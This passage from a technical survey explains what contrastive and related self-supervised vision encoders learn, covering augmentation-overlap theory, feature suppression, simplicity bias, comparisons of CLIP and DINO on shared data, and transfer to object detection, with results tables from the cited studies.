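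For example, if one direction separated both red from blue and circles from squares, the red pictures would be spread along it by shape, so the directional value for colour could not be small. If two labellings each have two classes, the same distance between class averages and a directional value of 0.03, the angle between their directions must be at least 69 degrees. At a directional value of 0.125, the guaranteed minimum drops to 45 degrees.

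To test this, Luthra and colleagues generated small pictures in which colour, background style, shape and size varied independently, and trained a ResNet-18 on them without labels. The separating directions for different properties overlapped considerably at first, but the typical cosine between them fell to near zero during training, so the encoder learned to represent the four properties almost separately.

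The independence was built into these pictures. In photographs, airplanes usually appear against the sky and trucks on roads, so a direction that separates sky from ground also partly separates airplanes from trucks. The theorem doesn't apply to such photographs, and an encoder can rely on the background without losing much accuracy.

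## Constructed datasets that show which similarities are learned

The study of CIFAR-10 neighbours raised two possible explanations, overlapping views and inductive bias, for why a bird and an airplane against the sky end up close together. Their closeness is not explained by the contrastive loss repelling the most similar images hardest, or by its similarity to a loss that uses labels, which holds even for random labels. The two possible explanations are hard to tell apart using photographs, because colour, shape, background and class vary together. Several groups therefore built datasets with controlled features and checked which of them the encoders had learned.

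### Chains of overlapping views

In *Chaos is a Ladder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give the example of photographs of two different cars, which may look almost the same when cropped to a wheel. Training pulls each wheel crop towards the other views of its own car, so the similar crops draw the two cars together. If the second car shares a different view with a third, such as a headlight, the third joins them even if it shares no view with the first. Wang and colleagues call this sharing of views augmentation overlap.

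Their proof uses a graph in which each image is a point, and a line joins two images if some altered version, or view, of one is identical to a view of the other. Suppose training gives all views of an image the same representation. Two joined images share a view, so they must have the same representation too. If chains of lines connect all the images of a class, the whole class must then have one representation. If no line joins images from different classes, the repulsion can push the classes apart.

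Real training never matches views perfectly. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, allow for this in a bound on the loss of a simple classifier that uses the class averages as its weights:

$$L_{\text{class}}\le L_{\text{contrastive}}+2D\varepsilon+4\sqrt{\alpha}+\frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Here ε is the largest distance between two views of one image, D measures the length of the chains within a class, α is the probability that two views of an image belong to different classes, and M is the number of negatives. D multiplies ε because small mismatches add up along a chain. Both losses include an adjustment for the number of candidates.

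The bound is loose. With ten equal classes, $L_{\text{class}}$ is 0 for a classifier that guesses and about −0.93 when the classes have collapsed to evenly spaced points. If only one pair of views in a hundred spanned two classes, the term 4√α would be 0.4. The formula is more useful for identifying what should help, such as shorter chains and closer matching, than for predicting accuracy.

An earlier version of the argument is more flexible. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, built their graph from all possible views of all possible photographs, not only those in the training set. Two French bulldogs that look quite different can then be linked through a series of intermediate bulldogs that nobody needs to have photographed. The strength of the link between two views, $w_{xx'}$, is the probability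 that one random photograph produces both. HaoChen and colleagues replaced InfoNCE with a similar loss that is easier to analyse:

$$\mathcal{L}(f)=-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

The first average runs over pairs of views of the same photograph and the second over random pairs. If representations had enough dimensions, minimizing the loss would make the dot product of two views equal to $w_{xx'}/(w_x w_{x'})$, where $w_x$ is the overall probability of view $x$. This ratio is how many times as often the two views come from the same photograph as they would by chance.

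In practice, a representation has far too few numbers to reproduce every ratio. The best approximation keeps the graph's broadest divisions, as does spectral clustering, an older method for cutting a graph into weakly connected pieces. Two bulldogs at opposite ends of a chain can therefore get similar representations even though no single photograph produces views of both.

HaoChen and colleagues proved that a linear classifier then has an error rate of at most about α/ρ², ignoring constants and logarithms. In their version, α is the error of the best guess at a photograph's class from a single view, and ρ is large when the graph is hard to cut into about half as many pieces as the representation has dimensions. A class can consist of several pieces, which could be different dog breeds, provided that the representation has more than twice as many dimensions as there are pieces. The theory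 is therefore compatible with classes that are locally dense but spread out.

It could also account for lookalikes from different classes, such as a bird and an airplane that share a patch of blue sky. HaoChen and colleagues assume that images from different classes rarely produce the same view, and give pictures of a husky and a Birman cat as an example. This assumption is plausible for crops that show fur, but less so for crops that show only sky.

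Wang and colleagues used artificial data to test the effect of overlap between views. They scattered points around class centres on a sphere and used an augmentation that moves each point by up to a radius r. Without augmentation, the trained representations mixed the classes. At r = 0.1 the classes separated, and at r = 1.5 they mixed again because views of different classes overlapped. For photographs, they measured how often a view's nearest neighbour came from a different image, which they call the confusion ratio. Stronger cropping raised the ratio measured before training, and final accuracy was highest with moderate cropping.

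During successful training, the confusion ratio gradually fell to about zero. Wang and colleagues take a large fall as a sign that training has used the overlap between views to bring images of the same class together, and a score based on the size of the fall tracked accuracy on three datasets. But no encoder can separate identical views, so a ratio near zero also implies that few of the sampled views coincided exactly, even though an untrained network represented many of them similarly.

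### Equally good solutions that scatter the classes

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, tested more directly whether views of different pictures overlap. For each CIFAR-10 class, they trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of the class's 5,000 training pictures a view came from. On new views of the same pictures, the network was right more than 99.5% of the time, compared with 0.02% for guessing. This agrees with the earlier search, which found no exact matches between views of lookalike CIFAR-10 pictures.

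The result is a problem for guarantees based on overlap. Saunshi and colleagues showed that if the source image can be identified from a view with 99.5% accuracy, the graph's connectivity is at most about 0.01. The error bound divides any confusion between classes by this connectivity, which multiplies it by at least about 100.

However, the test does not rule out overlap in HaoChen and colleagues' sense. They considered all possible photographs because two training images "almost never share the same augmentation image". A network that can tell 5,000 known pictures apart might fail if the collection also held millions of near-duplicates. The crops also kept at least 30% of each picture's area, so they were much less likely than tighter crops to isolate a wheel or a patch of sky.

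Considering all possible photographs creates a problem, because the encoder trains only on the actual pictures and has to generalize to the unseen ones that complete the chain. HaoChen and colleagues handle this by limiting the complexity of the network. Their explanation therefore also depends on the kind of functions a network can learn, although their main theorem does not emphasize this.

Without overlap, the loss alone doesn't favour a good arrangement over a bad one. Wang and Liu's thought experiment about two images trading places had already suggested this, and Saunshi and colleagues turned it into a theorem about accuracy. In the simplest case, where representations can have any length, the proof has three steps:

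1. Replace the representations of an image's views with their average. This cannot raise the loss.
2. Reassign the images to these points in any order. Every pair of points still counts equally, so the loss stays the same.
3. Count the possibilities. There are nearly 2^N ways to divide N images into two equal classes, but a linear classifier working with d numbers per image can produce only about N^d different divisions. For some orders, every linear classifier must therefore do badly.

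The formula implies that, for 50,000 images and 128 numbers per image, some arrangement has the same loss as the best one, yet no linear classifier can exceed about 62% accuracy with it on a two-class task, where guessing would give 50%. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the limit is about 53%.

### Fifty plus and minus ones

The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but not whether training finds them. To study that, Saunshi and colleagues built a dataset simple enough to analyse completely. Each "image" is a list of 50 numbers, all either 1 or −1. The sign of a weighted sum of the first ten numbers determines the label, which is one of two classes. An augmentation leaves these ten unchanged and multiplies the other forty by a random factor between 0 and 1.

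The first ten numbers correspond to the content of a picture, and the other forty to something like colour intensity, which can vary without changing the class. The scaling never changes a number's sign, so taking the sign of each number recovers the original list exactly. No two originals can therefore share a view, and overlap between views of different originals can't help.

Saunshi and colleagues compared two hand-built solutions with encoders they trained on 50,000 examples. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in the table is a small network with one hidden layer. Weight decay is a common training option that keeps a network's weights small.

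| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed, perfect | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed, spurious | 4.939 | 50% |
| MLP | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| MLP with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The two constructed solutions have the same loss, although one separates the classes perfectly and the other is no better than guessing. Among the trained encoders, the linear one has the worst loss and by far the best accuracy. The two MLPs are perhaps the most informative comparison, because they have the same architecture and nearly the same loss, yet weight decay raises accuracy by 15 points.

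The linear encoder succeeds because it can only form weighted sums of the fifty numbers and cannot take their signs. Any sum that includes the last forty changes when the augmentation rescales them. The random factor has a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3, so two views of one list share (1/2)²/(1/3), or three quarters, of the variation in each of the last forty numbers. They share all of the variation in each of the first ten. To match views, the linear encoder therefore favours the first ten, which happen to be the ones that matter for the label.

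The MLP can approximate the sign function, so it can also use the other forty numbers to tell lists apart. That lowers its loss but makes the label less prominent in the representation.

This suggests why lookalikes stay close even though the loss pushes them apart. In this dataset, lookalikes are two lists that share their first ten numbers but differ in some of the others. An encoder would lower the loss by moving them apart while keeping the views of each list together. A linear encoder cannot do both, because anything that separates the two lists also separates views of the same list. A network trained on photographs is far more flexible, but it may face a similar conflict. Cropping and recolouring change a picture greatly, and a network that learns to ignore such changes will probably also ignore many of the differences between two dark shapes against the sky.

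Saunshi and colleagues chose the labels to suit the linear encoder, which would have done much worse if the class had depended on a complicated combination of the last forty numbers. An encoder does better when what it can easily keep constant matches what defines the class, so a simple encoder isn't better in general.

### Pixels that identify the picture

Saunshi and colleagues got a similar result with CIFAR-10 pictures after replacing 16 of the 1,024 pixels in every view with a code computed from the original picture. The code barely changes how the picture looks, but it identifies the original with certainty. They trained three architectures on these views: a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which processes patches with fully connected layers.

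The transformer and the Mixer reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their accuracy was close to chance, evidently because they had learned to match views by the code. The ResNet kept its usual accuracy, although its loss was far from the minimum. A likely reason is that a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere and then averages over positions, which makes it hard to read a code from a few scattered pixels.

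With ordinary SimCLR augmentations and no code, the three architectures behaved alike. This left open whether architecture matters in normal use, so Saunshi and colleagues tried to produce a bad encoder under the same conditions. They subtracted the average representation of each picture's class before calculating the loss, which removed any reward for placing classes in different positions. The encoder had a low contrastive loss but poor accuracy. This method is impractical because it requires labels, but the experiment shows that bad solutions exist for ordinary pictures too and that ordinary training avoids them.

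They also found a case in which less overlap helped. A transformer trained on news articles, with either the first or the second half of the text as each view, learned representations that were of little use for predicting the topic. Adding the complete article as a third possible view made the representations predict the topic well, although this can only reduce the chance that two articles share a view.

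These experiments show that the grouping depends on inductive bias as well as on the loss and the augmentations. They are less informative about the bias of a real ResNet. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) addresses the objection by adding the architecture to the earlier theory. It shows that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others in the data. The result also removes the 2021 theorem's requirement that the representation have more dimensions than the data has clusters.

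### Large digits, small digits and random bits

If an encoder ignores some clusters, it may group a picture with several recognisable features by only one of them. Chen and colleagues studied this in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, the paper that split the loss into a matching term and a spreading term. They call it feature suppression, which happens when an encoder fails to learn one feature because an easier one already satisfies the loss.

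"Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses" overlaid handwritten digits on ImageNet photographs. Each photograph got one digit, copied to nine fixed positions before cropping so that most crops would contain it. The more distinct digit images there were, the more useful they were for telling photographs apart. As their number rose, SimCLR's representations became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. A supervised network trained on the object labels was hardly affected.

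Chen and colleagues got exact figures from a simpler dataset, in which they placed two handwritten digits on a blank canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and they varied the width of the other. After training a ResNet-18 on these pictures, they tested how well a linear classifier could recognise each digit separately.

| Width of the larger digit | Small digit, supervised | Small digit, SimCLR at τ = 0.05 | Small digit, SimCLR at τ = 0.2 | Larger digit, SimCLR at τ = 0.2 |
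|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 40 | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 99.0% |
| 60 | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 99.1% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 74.5% | 19.8% | 98.9% |
| 80 | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 99.4% |

An untrained network scores about 17% on the small digit. At a temperature of 0.2, SimCLR therefore learns almost nothing about the small digit once the other digit is at least 60 pixels wide. The supervised scores show that the small digit is still legible. The number of objects doesn't explain the failure either, because SimCLR's accuracy stayed at about 99% with eight digits of the same size on the canvas.

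Cropping probably explains part of this. A random crop is more likely to miss a small digit than a large one, so the large digit is more often visible in both views and is a more reliable way to match them. The same would apply to photographs of a small object against a large, uniform background.

In their most extreme test, Chen and colleagues gave each image extra channels alongside red, green and blue. These held a random number in binary code, the same at every pixel, and the augmentations left them unchanged, so both views of an image carried the same number. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of bits rose. On CIFAR-10, with fewer than 15 bits, the encoder ignored the colour channels completely. Larger batches, other contrastive losses and a memory of past negatives did not prevent this. A variational autoencoder, which learns by compressing and reconstructing images, was much less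 affected.

A few bits are enough because n bits give 2ⁿ possible numbers. In a batch of 1,024 images, an image shares its number with about 32 others if there are 5 bits, with one other if there are 10, and usually with none if there are 15. With 15 bits, the model can pick out the positive from the number alone almost every time, so learning about birds or airplanes would hardly lower the loss further. Chen and colleagues point out that larger batches don't solve this, because each extra bit doubles the batch size needed to make the number insufficient. Thirty bits would require more than a billion images per batch.

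In ordinary photographs, colour plays the same role as the random number, which is why SimCLR needs colour distortion. If one view of a bird is greenish and the other purple, an encoder that matches by colour will often choose the wrong image, so it has to use features that survive the change, such as shape or texture. Augmentation therefore determines which kinds of similarity the encoder can use for matching. A dark outline on a plain background survives cropping, blurring and recolouring fairly well, which may be why the encoder can group a bird with an airplane.

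Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are unrealistic, and that nobody can vary the competing features of real photographs as cleanly. In preliminary tests, the random bits also harmed BYOL, a label-free method without negatives, so suppression isn't specific to the contrastive loss. Still, the experiments show that an encoder can reach a low loss without learning a feature that is plainly visible in every training picture.

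### Negatives that share a feature

In the digit experiment, with the larger digit at 60 pixels, accuracy on the small one was 88.5% at a temperature of 0.05 and 24.9% at 0.2. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of temperature in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, using pictures that combine one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures.

Their encoders represented colour well at high temperatures but shape and texture badly. Lowering the temperature made them represent shape and texture better and colour worse. Robinson and colleagues found the same trade-off with a method that picks negatives similar to the anchor.

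Suppose an encoder has so far learned only colour, and the anchor is red. About a tenth of the negatives are also red. For illustration, say these have a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor and the rest have 0. The red negatives then receive 20% of the repulsion at a temperature of 1, 36% at 0.5 and 99.7% at 0.1. At 0.1, nearly all the repulsion is between red images. Colour can't separate them, so the encoder has to learn shape or texture.

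The same pressure can remove colour from the representation. Robinson and colleagues proved, for an idealised case with unlimited negatives, that if all the negatives share a feature with the anchor, every encoder with the lowest possible loss suppresses that feature. They also proved that with ordinary negatives, some encoders with the lowest loss distinguish a given feature and others suppress it. Like a similar result from Saunshi and colleagues, that result assumes that views of different images never coincide.

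A lower loss can even accompany a worse representation of some features. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on the coloured shapes, and those with a lower loss tended to be better at colour and worse at shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with digits laid over them, those with a lower loss tended to be better at recognising digits and worse at recognising objects. The loss is therefore a poor guide to which features an encoder has learned, although these correlations across varied settings don't show that reducing the loss does the damage.

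To avoid the trade-off, Robinson and colleagues make the matching task harder by shifting each negative's representation slightly towards the anchor and the positive's slightly away from it before computing the loss. This weakens the features the encoder currently relies on. They combine the altered loss with the ordinary one so that the encoder keeps those features while it learns new ones. They report less suppression and better accuracy on photographs and medical images.

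Wang and Liu found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at a moderate temperature, and they explained this by how far the loss pushes similar images apart. Temperature may also have changed which features the encoder used, and we can't separate the two effects from accuracy on one set of labels.

### Simple solutions and forgotten subclasses

Training settles on an easy feature even though an encoder that represents every feature could have the same loss. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent (the standard training procedure, which adjusts weights in small steps) to find simple solutions.

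One study analyses a linear encoder trained on artificial examples. Each example combines a class feature, a subclass feature, one of several irrelevant features and some noise. In the study's illustration, the class is dog or cat, the subclass is fluffy or not, and the irrelevant feature is a background such as grass or forest. The study measures simplicity by the overall size of the encoder's weights, so the simplest of the lowest-loss solutions is the one with the smallest weights.

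If the representation has too few dimensions to hold every feature, the simplest solution keeps the features that vary most across the examples and drops the rest, including the class feature if the backgrounds vary more. Another solution with the same loss keeps the class feature, but its weights are larger. In a simulation, Xue and colleagues strengthened one background feature and trained the encoder by gradient descent. The encoder dropped the class feature once the background varied more than the class feature, as the theory predicts for the simplest solution.

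Longer representations should therefore help, and they did when Xue and colleagues added one random bit to CIFAR-100 pictures. Accuracy on the 100 classes was 11.7% for the narrowest ResNet-18 and 38.5% for the widest, whose representation was 32 times as long. Wider networks usually classify better, so the improvement isn't all due to less suppression. Longer representations didn't solve the problem when 15 random bits were added to images of handwritten digits.

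A second theorem covers cases like that. If almost every image has an irrelevant feature of its own, and the augmentations preserve that feature but slightly disturb the class feature, the simplest solution drops the class feature, however long the representation is. Keeping the class feature then requires augmentations that disturb the irrelevant one, as recolouring does for colour.

Simplicity bias also affects training with labels, where it removes differences within a class. Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with Khosla and colleagues' supervised contrastive loss on CIFAR-100, using only the 20 broad groups as labels. Throughout training, they used linear classifiers to test how well the representations separated the 100 finer classes.

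Accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 passes through the data, reaching around 80% for some, such as rockets and roads, and then fell to a low level. Accuracy on the 20 groups never dropped. The network learned to tell rockets from the other vehicles in their group without labels that distinguished them, but later lost this ability. Filus and Żarski's supervised networks also changed late in training, when they pushed similar classes apart again.

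Xue and colleagues proved that every solution with the lowest supervised contrastive loss gives all training images in a class the same representation, but that some of these solutions still separate the subclasses of new images almost perfectly. The simplest solution does not separate them, and Xue and colleagues conjecture that simplicity bias leads gradient descent to it. This conjecture is unproven, and researchers still disagree about which kind of simplicity gradient descent favours in problems of this type.

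Label-free training tends to lose features that are hard to learn, while supervised contrastive training tends to lose those that its labels don't require. Xue and colleagues therefore trained with a weighted sum of the two losses. On CIFAR-100 with one random bit added, linear classifiers reached these accuracies:

| Loss | 100 finer classes | 20 broad groups |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 28.1% | 61.1% |
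| Label-free contrastive | 34.1% | 52.3% |
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 63.9% |

The combination did best on both tests, though its lead over label-free training on the finer classes was small. Without the random bit, the difference from supervised contrastive training was much larger, with 41.4% against 26.1% on the finer classes.

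## CLIP and DINO trained on the same ten million images

Most experiments with constructed datasets paired two views of one image, so they can't show whether grouping by looks comes from the contrastive loss or from the choice of pairs. Comparing CLIP with DINO helps to separate the two. CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining) uses a contrastive loss but pairs each image with its caption. DINO pairs views of one image, as SimCLR does, but uses no negatives. CLIP should group by looks more than DINO does if the contrastive loss is the cause, and less if pairing views is the cause.

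The original versions of CLIP and DINO are hard to compare because, counting repeats, CLIP processed 12.8 billion images during training and DINO only 384 million. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained both methods on the same images.

### What captions and views pull together

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together using the InfoNCE loss, with each image's own caption as the positive and the other captions in the batch as negatives. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) shows that this loss pushes an image's representation along a weighted sum of caption representations. The loss never compares two images directly, but it can still bring together the representations of a robin on a branch and a robin in flight, because the text encoder gives their captions similar representations. A bird and an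 airplane against the same sky usually have captions that name different things.

DINO's self-distillation matches a student network to its slowly updated copy, the teacher. Each network converts its representation of a view into probabilities over a set of learned categories, and the loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DINO}}=-\sum_k q_k\log p_k$$

where $q_k$ is the teacher's probability for category $k$ given one view and $p_k$ is the student's given another view. The formula contains no second image, so nothing pushes different images apart. (Giving every image the same output would also make the two networks agree, and Caron and colleagues prevent this by adjusting the teacher's outputs.) Nothing tells the networks that two robins belong together either, unless the robins look alike.

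### Same images, different neighbours

Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a collection of captioned web pictures. Both encoders were vision transformers of the same size, trained for 20 passes with the same optimiser and learning rate, but only CLIP used the captions. A linear probe on ImageNet scored 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO, so any difference in how they arrange images is unlikely to come from one encoder being better overall.

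To find such differences, Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of training images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. The pairs that only CLIP placed close together showed the same type of object or contained the same text, often in different styles or settings, while those that only DINO placed close together shared colours or style.

We would expect this if the pairs determine the grouping. But the published examples are a handful of about 50 trillion possible pairs, and they were chosen for being extreme, as were the bird and the airplane on CIFAR-10. Using the same cut-offs for both encoders is also a problem, because one encoder's similarities may be higher overall.

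Liu and colleagues checked their interpretation on two more sets of images. The first contained different letters and digits, which had an average similarity of 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP. The second contained repeating patterns such as grids and dots, which had an average similarity of 0.478 in DINO and 0.497 in CLIP. They conclude that CLIP is better at separating meaningful symbols and DINO is better at separating visual patterns.

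The result for letters is clear, but a difference of 0.019 is too small to establish the result for patterns. The letter scores also show the problem with the cut-offs, since two different letters average a similarity above 0.8 in DINO. Neighbour counts like those of Zhang and colleagues would avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of similarities within each encoder.

Linear probes on other datasets provide firmer numbers:

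| Dataset | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |

The gap between CLIP and DINO is large for cars. One car model comes in many colours, and people photograph it from many angles, so it is hard to identify by appearance, but a caption may name it. Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help with fine distinctions in general, but the flowers are an exception. Colour and shape may be enough to identify many flowers, although nobody has tested that explanation here.

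### Questions about pictures

Liu and colleagues also connected each encoder to a language model using LLaVA-1.5 and trained the combination to answer questions about images. On two benchmarks that require reading text in pictures, the CLIP version scored 47.5% and the DINO version 40.0%. This was the only large gap. The two versions were within 0.4 points of each other on general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts.

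The gap also depends on the language model. When Liu and colleagues replaced Vicuna-7B with the newer Qwen2-7B, the gap in reading text shrank to 3.8 points, and CLIP gained a 3.9-point lead on general questions. Some of the difference between encoders therefore reflects how well a particular language model can use each encoder's output.

Changing the form of CLIP's contrastive loss made little difference. SigLIP, a variant that classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch, averaged 40.8%, compared with 41.4% for the standard loss.

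DINO trains without negatives but still grouped images by colour and style, so grouping by looks does not require negatives. CLIP uses negatives but grouped images more by type of object, so a contrastive loss does not always lead to grouping by looks. The source of the pairs seems to matter more than whether the loss uses negatives, but Liu and colleagues' experiment cannot settle this because CLIP and DINO differ in their losses as well as their pairs.

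### Keeping the loss and changing the pairs

El Banani, Desai and Johnson had already come closer to isolating the effect of the pairs in *Learning Visual Representations via Language-Guided Sampling* (2023). They used RedCaps, a set of 12 million captioned images from Reddit. For each image, they used a language model to find the most similar caption elsewhere in the set, and treated the two images as a positive pair. The image encoder never processed text, and its loss compared images only with other images.

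They did this with SimCLR and SimSiam, which trains without negative pairs. The table gives average accuracy on up to 15 datasets. The few-shot test used five labelled images from each of five classes and classified each new image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the encoder's feature space.

| Method and test | Two views of one image | Two images with similar captions |
|---|---|---|
| SimSiam, linear probe | 65.7% | 71.2% |
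| SimCLR, linear probe | 68.5% | 78.2% |
| SimSiam, few-shot | 65.5% | 75.7% |
| SimCLR, few-shot | 66.7% | 82.5% |

In the few-shot test, switching the pairs from views to captions raised accuracy by 10 points for SimSiam and 16 for SimCLR. With the same pairs, SimCLR beat SimSiam by 1 point using views and 7 using captions. This supports the view that pairs matter more than negatives. Because the test relies on neighbours, it also reflects how the encoders arrange images. The same switch raised SimCLR's linear probe accuracy from 33.7% to 62.3% on car models and from 30.6% to 59.3% on bird species.

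The comparison is not fully controlled. The caption pairs used only cropping as augmentation, while the view pairs also used colour changes and other alterations. SimSiam also differs from SimCLR in more than its lack of negatives.

The benefit of captions seems to come from matching images by meaning rather than from language itself. El Banani and colleagues got a linear score of 78.3% when they chose the pairs with a network trained on ImageNet labels, as good as with captions. The score was 73.1% when they used a SimCLR network trained on ImageNet instead. Pairs of images that looked alike were better than two views of one image, but not as good as pairs selected by a network with access to labels or captions.

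Captions also have to describe the picture to be useful. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, compared CLIP with SimCLR, which also uses negatives, on the same images with the same augmentations and type of image encoder. With about 120,000 carefully captioned photographs, CLIP did slightly better on new datasets, averaging 57.5% against 56.0%. With 100,000 Flickr photographs and their owners' titles, CLIP did worse than SimCLR. Photographers often use titles to add something the picture doesn't show, so similar titles are weaker evidence of similar content.

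### Pairs that CLIP confuses and DINOv2 separates

Grouping images by type of object makes a representation less useful for questions about other details. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched ImageNet and another large collection for pairs of images with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, a later and larger version of DINO. CLIP missed differences such as the direction an animal was facing, the number of objects and the viewpoint. Captions often leave out such details, so CLIP's training does little to make it represent them prominently.

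Tong and colleagues wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. Guessing would get both questions about a pair right 25% of the time, and most of the vision-language models they tested in late 2023 did worse. When they replaced some of CLIP's features with DINOv2's in an early version of LLaVA, its score on the questions rose from 5.5% with CLIP alone to 18.7% with three quarters DINOv2, but its score for following instructions fell from 81.8 to 75.8.

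This test favours DINOv2 because Tong and colleagues chose only pairs that DINOv2 separated. A test built from pairs that CLIP separated and DINOv2 confused might well favour CLIP. The two encoders had also learned from different data. Liu and colleagues found the opposite for orientation, with DINO less sensitive to it than CLIP in the examples they examined. Extreme pairs can reveal possible differences between encoders, but not how common those differences are.

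An encoder can preserve the difference between two images even when their embeddings are very similar. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested pairs of pictures in which one object is to the left or right of another. According to *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, CLIP's embeddings of such pairs have an average similarity above 0.99. CLIP matched both pictures to the right captions for 1.9% of pairs, while LLaVA-1.5 did so for 93.2% using the same frozen image encoder.

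The two results rely on different parts of the encoder's output. CLIP compares the caption with one summary representation of the image, while LLaVA-1.5 receives a separate representation for each of 576 patches. When Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary, it got 8.7% of the pairs right, compared with 68.9% for a similarly trained version that used the patches. The patch representations therefore contained the information about position, and the usual measures of image similarity, which use the summary, hardly reflected it.

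### Cats, dogs and other groupings

Training on caption pairs doesn't produce compact classes either. In *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, Herzog and Wang (2026) used pictures of cats and dogs to search for others of the same animal. Some cat pictures were closer to a dog picture than to another cat picture. CLIP scored 87.1% on this search, DINOv2 81.8% and a larger DINOv3 network 84.3%. With a text query instead of a picture, CLIP scored 99.3%, so it could distinguish the animals almost perfectly even though it didn't group their pictures cleanly.

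Some researchers had blamed such mix-ups on CLIP's loss, which never compares images with images. Herzog and Wang tested this by comparing SigLIP with SigLIP2, which adds a DINO-like task that does compare images. The similarities of same-class and different-class pairs overlapped about equally in both models. A simpler explanation is that two pictures can be alike in many ways besides the animal they show, and a single similarity score combines them all.

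When Herzog and Wang kept only the directions that best distinguished the names of ImageNet classes, image searches by class improved, with or without the DINO-like task. The same step made CLIP slightly worse at finding street scenes with similar weather or time of day. CLIP therefore represents more than the type of object, and this extra information affects which images are neighbours.

### Two billion images

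Ten million images is a small set by current standards. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained CLIP and DINOv2 on the same 2 billion web images, with encoders of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They connected the encoders to a language model and tested them on 16 sets of questions about images. CLIP stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters, while DINOv2 kept improving and had the higher average score at 5 billion and above.

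Reading text was again DINOv2's weak point, but the choice of images made a large difference. These are the scores for encoders with 2 billion parameters on questions about text and charts. Each encoder processed 2 billion images, with repeats where the set was smaller:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| CLIP, all images | 36.1% |
| DINOv2, all images | 26.8% |
| DINOv2, only images containing text (50.3% of the set) | 33.2% |
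| DINOv2, only charts, tables and documents (1.3% of the set) | 40.4% |

An encoder can therefore learn to represent text well without captions if enough of its training images contain text. Fan and colleagues did not train CLIP on the filtered images, and doing so might have improved its score too. But the result shows that the gap in reading text that Liu and colleagues found is not inherent to training on views.

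These scores measure what a language model can extract from an encoder, not which images are neighbours. Fan and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring how well DINOv2's representations of Wikipedia images matched language models' representations of the captions. The match improved with larger encoders and improved more with more training images. Training on view pairs may therefore group images more by meaning as it scales up, and the colour and style matches seen with 10 million images may be less typical of the largest encoders.

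## Pretraining for object detection and other transfer tasks

People usually pretrain an encoder on a large image collection and then adapt it to a task with fewer labelled examples, such as object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object in a photograph and names it. The standard pretraining was once supervised training on ImageNet. Then MoCo, a contrastive method, scored 46.6 on PASCAL VOC, a detection benchmark with 20 kinds of object, against 42.4 for a supervised network. In *What Makes Instance Discrimination Good for Transfer Learning?*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked how pretraining could work better without ImageNet's labels, which had taken years to collect.

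These scores are average precision (AP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class label and overlaps the true box by a required amount. AP averages the results over required overlaps from 50% to 95%.

### Pretraining with and without labels

Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 200 passes, either with MoCo v2 or with labels and cross-entropy. They then fine-tuned each network by continuing to train all its layers on labelled images from the new task. They also added contrastive learning's augmentations to supervised training step by step. Besides VOC, they tested on COCO, a larger set of everyday scenes, and Cityscapes, where the network labels every pixel of a street photograph.

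| Task | Contrastive | Supervised, same types of augmentation | Supervised, best augmentations for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC detection | 48.5 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| COCO detection | 38.7 | 38.9 | 39.3 |
| COCO object outlines | 34.0 | 33.9 | 34.4 |
| Cityscapes | 78.6 | 78.8 | 78.8 |

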